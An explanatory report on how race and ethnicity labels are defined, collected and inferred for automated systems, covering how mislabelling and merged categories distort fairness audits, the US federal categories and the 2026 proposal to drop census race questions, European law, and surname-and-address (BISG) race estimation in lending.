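# Race and ethnicity labels in automated systems: how they are defined, the errors they hide, and what has replaced them

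## What race and ethnicity labels are and how they enter automated systems

A race or ethnicity label is the value that a dataset holds for a person's race or ethnicity. It may be "Black", "Korean", "Hispanic", several of these, or blank. Hospitals, lenders, courts and technology companies collect or estimate these labels and use them in automated systems. A medical formula may take the label as an input, and a company may use it to check whether a product fails more often for some groups. Some programs estimate the label from a name, an address or a photograph.

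Every race or ethnicity label depends on at least two decisions, often made by different people: which options to offer and which option fits a given person. Both affect the error rates that analysts later compute for each group.

### Race, ethnicity and ancestry as data fields

*Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* (Mickel, 2024) defines race by physical differences to which a society attaches meaning, and ethnicity by practices such as language, religion and ritual. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* (Hudson, van Staden et al., 2026) emphasizes hierarchy more, describing race as something people devised to rank others and ethnicity as a shared national or regional background and the history that goes with it. The US government describes its official categories as a "social–political construct" with no scientific basis,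 and the National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) repeats this disclaimer.

Ancestry is the part of the world a person's ancestors came from, either as the person reports it or as a laboratory estimates it from their genes. The National Academies' *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* (2023) treats race, ethnicity and ancestry as groupings based on descent. Researchers call any attribute they use to group people a descriptor, including attributes other than race, such as skin tone.

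A database reduces race and ethnicity to one or two columns with a fixed list of values. These may be coarse categories, such as "Asian", or granular categories within them, such as "Korean" and "Vietnamese". The lists vary widely, even within one US state. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* (Freed, Bogan and colleagues, 2024) compared the three largest children's health systems in Michigan. One offered 17 race options, another 6 and the third 49. A child of Lebanese parents could be recorded as "Middle Eastern or North African" in two of the systems, but would probably be recorded as "White" or "other" in the one with six options.

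People also change their answers. *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research*, a review, reports that about 9.8 million people, or 6.1% of those whose 2000 and 2010 US census responses could be matched, gave a different answer the second time. Of the people who reported more than one race in the 2000 census, only 40% did so again in a follow-up survey. These changes need not be mistakes, since someone with a Black parent and a White parent can truthfully tick one box on one form and two on the next.

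Racial labels mean different things in different countries. In Mickel's examples, a person of mixed descent who counts as Black in the United States counts as coloured in South Africa, and Aboriginal Australians count as Black in Australia but not in the United States. A developer who used a dataset with the Australian meaning of "Black" to test a product in Chicago would be testing it on people who would not be considered Black there.

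### Where a label comes from

A label can come from the person, from an observer, from an official record or from a calculation.

A self-reported label is one the person chose. Researchers usually treat it as the reference standard, since no laboratory test can determine someone's race. It still depends on the wording of the question, and officials may recode the answer afterwards. Two Princeton sociologists have argued that a change in official coding largely explains the 276% rise in the number of multiracial people in the US census between 2010 and 2020. The Census Bureau disputes this and points to millions more people who gave multiple responses, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday.

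An observed label is one that another person assigned from the subject's appearance. The US census began with observed labels in 1790. According to *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, the census-taker classified the members of each household by looking at them and put people of mixed parentage under "All other free persons". The census now relies on self-identification, but Freed and colleagues note that hospital staff who feel uncomfortable asking about race may still enter their best guess.

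Official records are convenient, but an analyst who receives a hospital or court file usually cannot tell which race labels people reported themselves and which someone else guessed. To check the accuracy of hospital records, Freed and colleagues gave 4,333 parents and guardians a form with the same options that their hospital used, and compared the answers with the child's record. The complete set of race labels matched for 41% to 78% of the children, depending on the health system. When the researchers assigned each multiracial child to a single minority group, with Black taking priority, and merged the options into five or six broad categories, agreement rose to between 79% and 88%. Part of that increase is automatic, because a Vietnamese child whom the hospital lists as Chinese counts as a match once both labels become "Asian".

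Records seem especially prone to losing second and third labels. *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record* compared survey responses with hospital records for 561 children at a Kansas City hospital. The survey listed two or more categories for 26.8% of the children, while the hospital record did so for 11.6%.

An inferred label is an estimate that a statistical method or model makes from other data. It may be a single category or a set of probabilities, such as 70% Black, 25% White and 5% other. Companies infer race because many of them do not ask users about it, or know it for only a small fraction of users. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a system, already in large-scale use, that estimates such probabilities for a platform's members. Its privacy protections let the company check its AI for racial bias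 without exposing anyone's estimated race.

### What systems use the label for

When the label is a model input, it changes the prediction. For years, a widely used formula for kidney function gave Black patients a different result from other patients with the same blood test values. Using race as an input also raises a legal problem in the United States. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, notes that an algorithm's use of race faces strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard in US constitutional law, while its use of gender faces the less demanding intermediate scrutiny.

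When the label defines an audit group, it does not change the system's predictions. After the predictions are made, an analyst sorts people by label and compares how often the system was wrong for each group.

The label can also be what the model predicts. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, report that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. A hospital that deletes the race column may therefore leave much of the same information in the other columns. This is one reason for the long dispute over whether to abandon race categories. *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018) argues that a system that ignores the categories will reproduce the racial inequality in its data, while one that uses them must rely on categories that are themselves unequal.

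When a platform estimates its members' race and then uses those estimates to audit its products, race is first a prediction target and then an audit group. Any errors in the estimates carry over into the audit.

### Measures of error

Suppose a hospital uses a model to screen 1,000 patients for a disease that 100 of them have. The model flags 90 of the ill patients and 45 of the healthy ones.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
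|---|---|---|
| False negative rate, or miss rate | Share of true positives that the system misses | 10 of the 100 ill patients: 10% |
| False positive rate | Share of true negatives that the system wrongly flags | 45 of the 900 healthy patients: 5% |
| Base rate | How often the predicted outcome actually occurs in a group | 100 of the 1,000 patients are ill: 10% |
| Calibration | Agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency | Of 200 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 40 turn out to be ill |
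| Disaggregated evaluation | Reporting performance separately for each group | The model misses 3 of 50 ill men (6%) and 7 of 50 ill women (14%) |

The two error rates have different denominators, and neither gives the chance that a flag is wrong. In this example the false positive rate is 5%, but a third of the flagged patients (45 of 135) are healthy.

### How a label can distort an error rate

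The simplest distortion is averaging. Suppose 1,000 people in a coarse category have the disease, and the system misses 5% of the 900 in one granular group and 40% of the 100 in another. It misses 45 + 40 = 85 people, so the miss rate for the category is 8.5%. That average is correct, but it hides the 40% miss rate in the smaller group. Each group counts in proportion to its size, so the smaller a group is, the less its errors affect the average. If the groups had 980 and 20 people instead, the category's miss rate would be 5.7%.

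Reporting the groups separately solves this but makes the estimate for each group less certain. If a system misses 40 of 100 people, the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate runs from about 30% to 50%. If it misses four of ten, the observed rate is still 40%, but the interval runs from about 12% to 74%. Analysts who merge small groups are often worried about this uncertainty, and the concern is legitimate.

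Different base rates cause problems even when a system applies the same rule to everyone. In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model that gives each person in two groups of 1,000 a predicted risk of either 20% or 60%. The predictions are perfectly calibrated in both groups, and the hospital follows up everyone whose predicted risk is above 50%.

| | Group A | Group B | A and B merged |
|---|---|---|---|
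| People with a predicted risk of 60% | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| People with a predicted risk of 20% | 500 | 900 | 1,400 |
| Base rate | 40% | 24% | 32% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 5% | 18% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 75% | 44% |

Healthy people in group A are about six times as likely as those in group B to get a needless follow-up, and ill people in group B are three times as likely as those in group A to go without one. These rates differ because more of group A lies above the threshold, not because the model is wrong about either group. An audit that merged the two groups would report error rates of 18% and 44%, which don't match the rates in either group.

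When groups have different base rates, equalising their error rates makes the share of correct flags differ between them. If *p* is a group's base rate, that share equals *p*(1 − FNR) / [*p*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*)FPR], where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. If these are 10% and 5% for every group, two thirds of the flags are correct in a group with a base rate of 10%, but only 27% in a group with a base rate of 2%. An auditor therefore has to decide whether equal error rates or equal shares of correct flags matter for the decision at hand. The choice of categories also affects the result, because redrawing a group's boundary changes its base rate.

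Mislabelling usually makes differences between groups look smaller. Suppose the true miss rates for two groups are 10% and 30%, and a fifth of the people in each labelled group belong to the other. The measured rates are then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14% for the first group and 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26% for the second, so the measured gap is 12 percentage points instead of 20. In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − *a* − *b*), where *a* and *b* are the shares of each labelled group that belong to the other. If both shares are one half, the measured gap is zero.

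That formula applies when mislabelled people have the same error rate as the rest of their true group. If they don't, the measured gap can be larger than the true one. Suppose two groups each have 100 ill people, and the system misses 10 in the first group and 30 in the second, a gap of 20 percentage points. If the data wrongly place 20 of the second group's ill people in the first, and the system missed none of those 20, the measured miss rates would be 10 out of 120 (8.3%) and 30 out of 80 (37.5%), a gap of about 29 points.

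Hospital data show that wrong labels can raise or lower a group's measured rate. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* examined how wrong labels in Florida affected the measured rates of severe maternal morbidity, meaning serious complications around childbirth. The same arithmetic applies to a model's error rates. Across the state, the wrong labels made little difference, except that they inflated the rate for American Indian and Alaska Native women. Within individual hospitals, they appeared to lower the rates for White women, Asian and Pacific Islander women, and especially Hispanic women. Data that are accurate enough for statewide rates may therefore give misleading rates for a single hospital.

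In the Michigan study, the records missed many Black children but wrongly listed few others as Black. One health system's records listed 193 children as Black, and the parents agreed in 188 cases. But the parents described 265 children as Black. An audit of that health system based on its records would have left out 29% of the children whose parents described them as Black. Its results would be right only if the health system treated the omitted children the same way as those included.

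### How fairness researchers have chosen their categories

Algorithmic fairness researchers study whether automated decisions disadvantage particular groups, so they often have to choose labels for those groups. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) examines how they did this in the field's early years. Abdu read and coded the whole sample, which consisted of 60 full papers about fairness that mentioned race, from the 2018 to 2020 meetings of FAccT, a leading conference in the field.

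In 24 of the papers, race was only an example or a topic of discussion. Another 12 used an abstract group variable, which a user could later replace with race, sex or anything else. The remaining 24 named specific categories, using 14 different schemes between them. Eleven papers compared Black people with White people, three compared White with non-White, and two compared Black with non-Black. Eight papers had more than two groups and used nine different lists of them. Seven of those lists included Hispanic people, and five included Asian people. Two computer vision papers used skin tone. Some papers used several schemes, so these counts overlap. No paper used the exact categories of the US census.

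Papers often merged groups but rarely explained how or why. Only 3 of the 24 papers disclosed how they handled multiracial people: one gave them a "mixed" label, one counted them as "other" and one dropped them. Four papers reported results under more than one scheme, but only one explained why, saying that it had combined groups with few observations to make the statistics more robust. Another began with seven values, then reduced them to five and then to two. The Asian and Hispanic categories disappeared at the second step, and the paper did not make clear whether the people in them had been moved into "other" or excluded from the analysis.

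Of the 60 papers, 13 gave a reason for their categories. Among the 24 that named specific categories, 9 did. Five papers cited the categories' relevance to the setting they studied. Earlier research, the available data and technical limits were each cited in four papers, and scientific virtues such as consistency or precision in three. For example, some researchers created only two groups because their algorithms could not accept more.

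Abdu and colleagues accept that different settings may call for different categories, but they object to leaving the choice unexplained, partly because someone could hide discrimination by choosing categories that make the groups' results look equal. This could easily happen because combining groups averages their results. An earlier critique, *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), went further and objected to treating race as a single variable with a handful of interchangeable values.

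The analysis is dated, covers only three years of one conference, and depends on one person's coding, but a later and broader count had similar results. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) reviewed 142 papers published up to June 2021. Of these, 69 used data assembled by the news organisation ProPublica on COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The data has six race categories, and 59 of the papers gave enough detail to reconstruct how they handled these categories. One paper kept all six, 20 merged some, and 38 discarded some defendants entirely. Of the 59 papers, 53 ended up with just two groups. Only the paper that kept all six categories retained Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups.

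Such choices can determine which model looks fairest. Simson and colleagues showed this with data from a Portuguese bank, which nine papers had prepared in seven different ways. The papers differed in which version of the data they used and how they grouped customers by age, job or marital status, so the example does not involve race. The researchers ranked 13 models under each preparation. The rankings by predictive performance were similar, with an average correlation of 0.75, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The rankings by fairness had an average correlation of 0.04, so knowing which model was fairest under one preparation would barely help predict which was fairest under another.

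Simson and colleagues checked papers from 2023 and found that researchers still used mostly the same datasets and protected attributes, but they did not check how those papers merged groups. More recent surveys have counted how many papers address race. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) reviewed 189 papers on AI bias and found that 57 dealt with race or ethnicity and 151 with gender. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to help classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and counted 254 that focused on race.

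The best recent evidence on the categories themselves is Wang's 2025 judgement, rather than a count, that work on fair machine learning still generally includes only Black and White. Wang also criticised the habit of treating groups as interchangeable. One of Wang's examples is a well-known test of stereotypes in language models, whose makers applied each stereotype they had collected to every group on their list. They therefore turned the sentence that women should not be in science and engineering into one about Asians. The test counted this as a stereotype too, although the common stereotype about Asians is the opposite.

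## The US federal categories and the proposal to drop the census question

Most US hospitals, schools and employers use race and ethnicity options taken or adapted from one federal document, Statistical Policy Directive No. 15. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that oversees federal statistics, issued it in 1977 and revised it in 1997 and 2024. Federal agencies must follow it whenever they collect race data, including in the civil rights reports they require from companies and state and local governments. Employers that must report on their workforce in these categories have little reason to keep their own records in different ones.

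The directive sets the options for agencies that ask about race, but it does not require any agency to ask. That became important in 2026, when the Census Bureau proposed to stop asking.

### From four races to seven categories

The 1977 directive listed four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and recorded Hispanic origin separately. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026), agencies had to put a person of mixed descent into the one category that best matched how the community saw them. The 1997 revision made self-identification the preferred method, let people choose more than one race, and split Asians and Pacific Islanders into two categories. A standard form then had a question about Hispanic or Latino ethnicity, followed by a question listing five races.

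The separate questions worked badly for many Hispanic people. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of those who identified as Hispanic or Latino, more than 23 million people, either reported no race or were classified only as "some other race" (OMB, 2024). Congress requires the census to offer "some other race", but most other federal forms could not include it under the 1997 rules. The Brennan Center's *New Census Questions Are Critical Step Toward Improved 2030 Count* explains that many Latinos see Latino as their main identity, so none of the listed races fits when a form asks about race separately. Anyone auditing an automated system can therefore learn little from the race column about almost half of the Hispanic people in the data.

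The 2024 revision replaced the two questions with one: "What is your race and/or ethnicity?" People can select one or more of seven categories, and a single selection counts as a complete answer. Five are the races from the 1997 directive, and Hispanic or Latino is now the sixth. The seventh, Middle Eastern or North African, is new. The 1997 directive counted people with those origins as White.

Agencies must now also collect more detailed categories unless OMB exempts them. Under "Asian", for example, a form has to offer Chinese, Asian Indian, Filipino, Vietnamese, Korean and Japanese, with space to write in other groups such as Hmong. OMB chose the largest groups in each broad category because small samples often stop agencies from publishing results. The smallest groups benefit least, since analysts have to identify them from written answers. Agencies that record race by looking at people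 need only the seven broad categories.

Much of the evidence for the revision came from the 2015 National Content Test, in which the Census Bureau tried different questions on a nationally representative sample of 1.2 million housing units and re-interviewed about 75,000 respondents. The combined question sharply reduced the number of Hispanic people who chose "some other race". Adding a Middle Eastern or North African box also changed how many people chose the existing categories. The share of Sudanese respondents who chose Black fell from 98.4% to 87.2%, and 8.0% chose the new box. Among Armenians, the share who chose White fell from 90.8% to 79.0%, and 12.6% chose the new box, while no Somali respondents did.

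Small changes in wording can also affect how people answer. An expert group advising OMB wanted the form to include the sentence "Note, you may report more than one group." Later testing found that this sentence made people considerably less likely to select several groups, so OMB left it out.

### How the same person is coded under each scheme

The table shows how four people might appear in federal data before and after the revision.

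| Person | 1997 scheme | 2024 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Lebanese American who selects the new category | Not Hispanic; White | Middle Eastern or North African |
| Lebanese American who selects the new category and White | Not Hispanic; White | Middle Eastern or North African, and White |
| Afro-Latina who sees herself as both Latina and Black | Hispanic; Black | Hispanic and Black if she selects both, or only Hispanic if she selects one |
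| Mexican American who identifies with none of the five races | Hispanic; race blank, or "some other race" on the census | Hispanic |

These changes can alter a system's measured error rate even when the system stays the same. Suppose a hospital's model screens 1,000 ill patients whom the 1997 scheme counts as White. It misses 95 of the 950 with European origins (10%) and 15 of the 50 with Middle Eastern or North African origins (30%), so the miss rate for White patients is 11% (110 of 1,000). The hospital then adopts the 2024 form, all 50 select the new category instead of White, and the White miss rate falls to 10%. A manager who had updated the software that month might wrongly credit the update for the drop.

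The new form also shows the 30% miss rate, which the old one did not. That rate is based on only 50 patients, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 19% to 44%.

An analyst who wants to compare the two periods can merge the new category back into White. This works for most Lebanese Americans but would misplace some Sudanese Americans, who would probably have chosen Black on the old form. Reassigning people by their granular category is safer, if the hospital kept it. Splitting the old White category is harder, because a record that contains only "White" doesn't show whether the patient's family came from Lebanon or Ireland.

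Agencies also differ in how they count people who belong to two groups, which complicates the Afro-Latina example. Under the 1997 scheme, most civil rights reports counted Hispanic people only as Hispanic, whatever race they gave, so an Afro-Latina employee would be missing from her employer's count of Black workers. The 2024 directive requires agencies to use the same counting rule for all seven categories in a table, including Hispanic. It encourages them to use one or more of three methods: count people in every category they selected, list common combinations separately, or put everyone who selected more than one category into a single multiracial or multiethnic group.

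Suppose a model screens 400 ill patients who are Black and not Hispanic and misses 80 of them (20%). It also screens 100 who are both Black and Hispanic and misses 40 (40%). The miss rate for Black patients then depends on the form and the counting method:

| How the hospital defines Black patients | Ill patients | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 form, everyone who selected Black | 500 | 120 | 24% |
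| 1997 form, leaving out Hispanic patients | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| 2024 form, everyone who selected Black, if all 100 Black Hispanic patients select both | 500 | 120 | 24% |
| 2024 form, everyone who selected Black, if half of the 100 select only Hispanic and the model misses 40% of each half | 450 | 100 | 22% |
| 2024 form, only patients who selected Black and nothing else | 400 | 80 | 20% |

One of the main disputes about the combined question was whether many Afro-Latinos would select only Hispanic, which would shrink the recorded Afro-Latino population. The evidence is mixed. In one-to-one interviews, about half of the participants selected only Hispanic on the combined question, although they had selected both Hispanic and Black when the researchers recruited them. But the National Content Test found no significant difference in the size of the Afro-Latino population between the combined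 and separate questions, and a slightly higher estimate when the combined question included detailed categories. The test is better evidence about population totals, because such interviews are meant to show how people understand a question. The interviews still suggest that an audit based on the new form could miss many people who consider themselves Black. OMB made this issue a priority for further research.

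### Why the multiracial population more than tripled

How officials process the answers can change the groups as much as the question does. The 2010 census recorded 9 million people with two or more races (2.9% of the population), and the 2020 census recorded 33.8 million (10.2%). Contreras (2026) reports in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* that the Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of the increase to changes in question design, coding and processing.

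The Census Bureau (2024) uses "coding" to mean giving each answer a number that determines where it appears in the published tables. The 2020 form added write-in lines under "White" and "Black", and the Bureau processed more of what people wrote. Someone who ticked only "White" and wrote in a Latin American origin could then be counted as both White and "some other race". The Princeton sociologists who dispute the multiracial increase object to this step because it turns a person's origin into a second race they never selected. The Bureau accepts that processing mattered, so the disagreement is mainly about how much of the increase it explains.

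An analyst who excludes multiracial people would lose about 3% of the population under the 2010 procedures and 10% under those of 2020. Much of the increase was among Latinos, so the loss would not be random. OMB warns that putting everyone with several races into one group can also remove more than half of the people who identify as American Indian or Alaska Native, or as Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, from those categories. It asks agencies that use this method to publish a second count as well.

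### Delays to the 2024 revision

In December 2024 the Bureau was preparing to use the combined question in the 2030 census and in the 2027 American Community Survey, its largest survey, according to its *Updates to Race/Ethnicity Standards for Our Nation*. The Trump administration took office the next month, and in 2025 a White House official said it was reconsidering the revision, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census that would reshape voting maps* (2026). Project 2025, the policy agenda of the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, had already called for a thorough review of the changes, citing concerns that the new data could be skewed to support progressive politics.

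In September 2025, OMB (2025) moved the deadline for compliance from March 28 to September 28, 2029, and gave agencies until March 2026 to submit their plans. The revised standards stayed in effect, and the Census Bureau still proposed in December 2025 to put the combined question on the American Community Survey starting in 2027. In March 2026, OMB (2026) gave agencies another year to submit their plans, until March 28, 2027.

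The Bureau's next notice about the survey, in May 2026, did not mention the new question, as the Census Project, a group that follows census policy, pointed out in *Follow-up FRN on the ACS and Puerto Rico Community Survey* (2026). The Bureau had dropped the planned change, citing OMB's latest extension. This was a weak reason, since OMB had postponed only the agencies' plans, not the 2029 compliance deadline. The Bureau also kept the 2020 race and ethnicity questions in its 2026 field test in Huntsville, Alabama, and Spartanburg, South Carolina.

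Some other agencies have already changed their surveys, so federal datasets will use a mix of the two schemes for several years. A developer who combines these datasets will find Lebanese Americans under White in one file and under Middle Eastern or North African in another.

### The proposal to stop asking about race in the census

On September 10, 2026, the Bureau proposed to remove the race and ethnicity questions from the 2030 census. Every census since the first, in 1790, has recorded race in some form. The proposed rule would bar the questions from the main census form and any other questionnaire used to count the population. It would also bar questions about sexual orientation. A separate part of the rule would exclude noncitizens without green cards from the counts that determine each state's seats in the House of Representatives. The Bureau presents the two parts as independent,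 so it could adopt one without the other.

The Census Bureau's main argument for dropping the question is constitutional. In *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), it argues that the census exists to divide House seats among the states, that the count "should be colorblind", and that questions about "immaterial personal characteristics, such as race" should not distort it. Contreras reports that the Bureau also gives two practical reasons. A shorter form might persuade more people to respond, and government records could reduce the need to ask certain questions.

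The Bureau could test the claim about response rates by sending forms with and without the race questions to random samples of households and comparing how many reply. Its 2026 field test could not provide this comparison because the form included the race questions.

The constitutional argument concerns the purpose of the census, but opponents of the proposal begin with its other uses. States use the race tables to draw voting districts, and courts and agencies use them to enforce the Voting Rights Act and other anti-discrimination laws. Local governments also depend on the census for funding. The National Association of Counties' *Proposed Rule on the 2030 Census* (2026) says that census data help determine how the federal government distributes $2.8 trillion a year across 353 programmes, though that figure covers all census data, not just race.

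#### Who would assign the labels

Civil rights advocates also argue that the government would gain more power to decide people's race for them. The Bureau already combines government and other records to work out the race and ethnicity of people in administrative data. Contreras reports that it has not said whether it would use that system to produce the detailed racial counts the census now provides. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation, objected to the proposed use of tax and other administrative records to check or fill in people's data, and argued that the proposal as a whole would worsen the undercount of Latinos.

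Using records would replace a new self-reported label with an older one, which may be out of date or a clerk's guess. The Michigan hospital records often disagreed with parents' answers, though federal records could be more or less accurate than the hospital's. Errors would be hard to measure because the census would no longer collect the answers needed to check them.

Directive 15 also favours asking people directly, since it requires agencies to collect self-reported labels wherever possible and allows them to match people to existing records when self-reporting is not possible. The Census Bureau will send a form to households across the country in 2030 anyway, so it would struggle to argue that self-reporting was not possible.

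Some commenters on the 2024 revision noted that, for studying how people are treated because of the race others think they are, a label assigned by an observer can be a better measure than one people choose themselves. But a label taken from old records would not reliably show how others see someone either.

#### What other surveys could replace

Under the proposal, the federal government could still collect race data through the American Community Survey and other surveys. But the American Community Survey goes to a sample of households each year, while the census is meant to count everyone. A sample can give good estimates for a large group in a large state, but not for a few hundred Hmong or Samoan residents of one town.

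Other surveys also depend on the census. Suppose a fifth of a county's residents are Black, but only a tenth of the people who answer a survey are. Statisticians correct this by giving each Black respondent's answers about twice the weight, which requires knowing the true share. For nearly every other survey, that information comes ultimately from the census, according to Hands Off Our Census (2026), a campaign by organisations that support the existing census. If the question were dropped, statisticians could update the 2020 counts with data on births, deaths and migration, but the errors would grow each year. Methods that infer race from surnames and addresses would have the same problem, since they rely on census race tables.

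#### Where the proposal stands

The Bureau first gave the public until October 13 to comment, then extended the deadline to November 2. Hands Off Our Census counted 149,928 comments. Most opposed the rule, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). An outside analysis of the first 52,424 published comments found that 86% opposed the proposal as a whole and 88% discussed the removal of the race and ethnicity questions. These figures do not measure public opinion, because people who feel strongly are more likely to comment and advocacy groups had urged their supporters to write.

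153 House Democrats wrote against the rule, and 45 House Republicans wrote in support of it. More than 200 advocacy groups joined a comment led by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, and many Native American tribes sent their own comments.

By early December 2026 the Bureau had not issued a final rule. It must send Congress the topics for the 2030 census by April 1, 2027, and the exact questions by April 1, 2028. Congress has final authority over the census, and opponents are likely to challenge the rule in court if the Bureau adopts it. A new administration could also try to reverse it in 2029, but by then the Bureau will be preparing to print the forms. The National Association of Counties notes that writing criteria into federal regulations, rather than issuing them as notices for each census, makes them harder to change.

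If the Bureau withdraws the proposal, it would need to use the combined question in the 2030 census, which comes after the directive's September 2029 deadline, unless OMB postponed or revised the directive again.

### How European law differs

Several European countries already run a census without asking about race or ethnicity. In France, the Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity could not be based on ethnic origin or race. French statisticians therefore rely largely on nationality and on where people and their parents were born. Germany's official statistics use migration background. These measures miss some people an audit for racial bias would need to include. A Black French citizen whose parents were born in Paris looks the same in such data as a White one. Great Britain's approach is closer to that of the United States, and its census has asked about ethnic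 group since 1991.

European data protection law treats racial and ethnic origin as sensitive data, which organisations may use only under specific exceptions. The EU AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence, created an exception for bias testing. Under the original 2024 text, which EU lawmakers amended in 2026, the developer of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, may use sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The developer must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data, not share them with other organisations, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The Act does not provide the racial and ethnic labels needed for testing, and France has no national table of residents by race that a company could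 use instead.

The 2024 text also bans systems that use biometric data, such as images of faces, to sort individuals by race. It exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so a company may still label test photographs to check whether its product works equally well for different groups. The ban does not cover software that infers ethnicity from names and addresses, because these are not biometric data, but the general restrictions on sensitive data may still apply.

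## Inferring race from surname and address in lending

In the United States, regulators and lenders routinely infer race from surnames and addresses because federal law stops most lenders from asking applicants their race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, and Regulation B, which implements the act, restricts what they may ask. A lender that doesn't know applicants' race cannot deliberately use it, but also cannot count how many Black applicants it turned down.

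Mortgages are the main exception, because another federal law requires most mortgage lenders to collect and report applicants' race. A bank may have to ask a customer's race when she applies for a mortgage but be forbidden to ask when she applies for a car loan. Congress also ordered lenders to collect demographic data on small businesses that apply for credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency in charge of Regulation B, narrowed that requirement in 2026, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026).

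For other loans, federal guidelines tell bank examiners to consider estimating race indirectly, as Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer explain in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025). The CFPB published an assessment of its own method in 2014. The CFPB and the Justice Department relied partly on such estimates in a $98 million settlement with Ally Financial over racially biased lending, according to Greengard and Gelman's *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2024). Many lenders run similar calculations on their own decisions.

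### How BISG works

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed to study differences in medical care. It combines census tables on the racial make-up of each common surname and each neighbourhood to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each racial group.

The calculation starts from Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability with new evidence. Below, the vertical bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to".

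P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(surname, place | race) × P(race)

No public table shows how common each surname is among the people of each race in each neighbourhood. BISG gets around this by assuming that surname and place are independent given race. In other words, if you already know that someone is White, learning that her name is Smith tells you nothing about where she lives. The first term then splits in two:

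P(surname, place | race) = P(surname | race) × P(place | race)

Bayes' rule also makes P(surname | race) proportional to P(race | surname) / P(race), and the same goes for place. Substituting both gives the BISG formula:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(race | place) / P(race)

The surname table and the neighbourhood table both reflect the country's racial make-up, so multiplying them without the division would count that make-up twice.

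Suppose half of the people with an applicant's surname are Black and slightly fewer are White, and the applicant lives in a mostly White neighbourhood:

| | Black | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with this surname | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| People in this neighbourhood | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| National population | 12% | 60% | 28% |
| Surname × neighbourhood ÷ national | 0.417 | 0.600 | 0.018 |
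| Probability, after dividing by the total of 1.035 | 40% | 58% | 2% |

Going by the surname alone, the applicant is more likely to be Black than White. Adding the address reverses this, because the neighbourhood has a larger share of White people and a smaller share of Black people than the country as a whole. If the calculation had not divided by national shares, the estimate would have been 12% Black and 87% White.

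### Why the probabilities can be wrong

#### Surnames and places that go together

The independence assumption is often false, partly because the categories are coarse. Greengard and Gelman point out that Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, while Asian surnames across the river in Manhattan are much more likely to be Chinese. BISG has only one Asian category, so it cannot account for this difference.

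To isolate the effect of the assumption, Greengard and Gelman took all of BISG's inputs from Florida's voter records, in which people report their race. Even with exact inputs, BISG underestimated the number of Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and by at least 25% in nearly half of all counties. It underestimated the number of Asian and Pacific Islander voters in 90% of counties, and by at least 25% in 40% of all counties.

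Their solution, a calibrated version of BISG, uses raking, which repeatedly rescales estimates until they match totals from other sources. If BISG estimates that a state has 800,000 Hispanic voters but a federal survey estimates a million, raking raises every voter's probability of being Hispanic, rescales each person's probabilities so that they add up to 100%, and repeats both steps until the totals agree. The calibrated version also uses voter files to count the people with each surname in each county, so it doesn't need to assume that surname and place are independent. When Greengard and Gelman started from census tables, as most users do, raking reduced the average error from 10% to 4% in Florida and from 7% to 3% in North Carolina.

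A lender cannot copy this approach directly because it has no independent count of its applicants by race. Car loan applicants may differ from both registered voters and the general population. As a partial remedy, Fisher and colleagues suggest replacing the national shares in the formula with the racial make-up of people with similar incomes.

#### Surnames missing from the census list

The census surname table lists only names that at least 100 people share, and about 10% of the population has a rarer one. For these people, BISG usually uses each group's share of the national population in place of surname data. Those shares cancel out of the formula, so the estimate depends only on the make-up of the neighbourhood. If the applicant in the example had an unlisted surname, the estimate would be 10% Black and 80% White.

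In *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) found that unlisted surnames are more common in some groups than others. In the voter files of North Carolina and Florida, 16% to 18% of Asian voters and 10% to 12% of Hispanic voters had unlisted surnames, compared with 6% to 11% of White voters.

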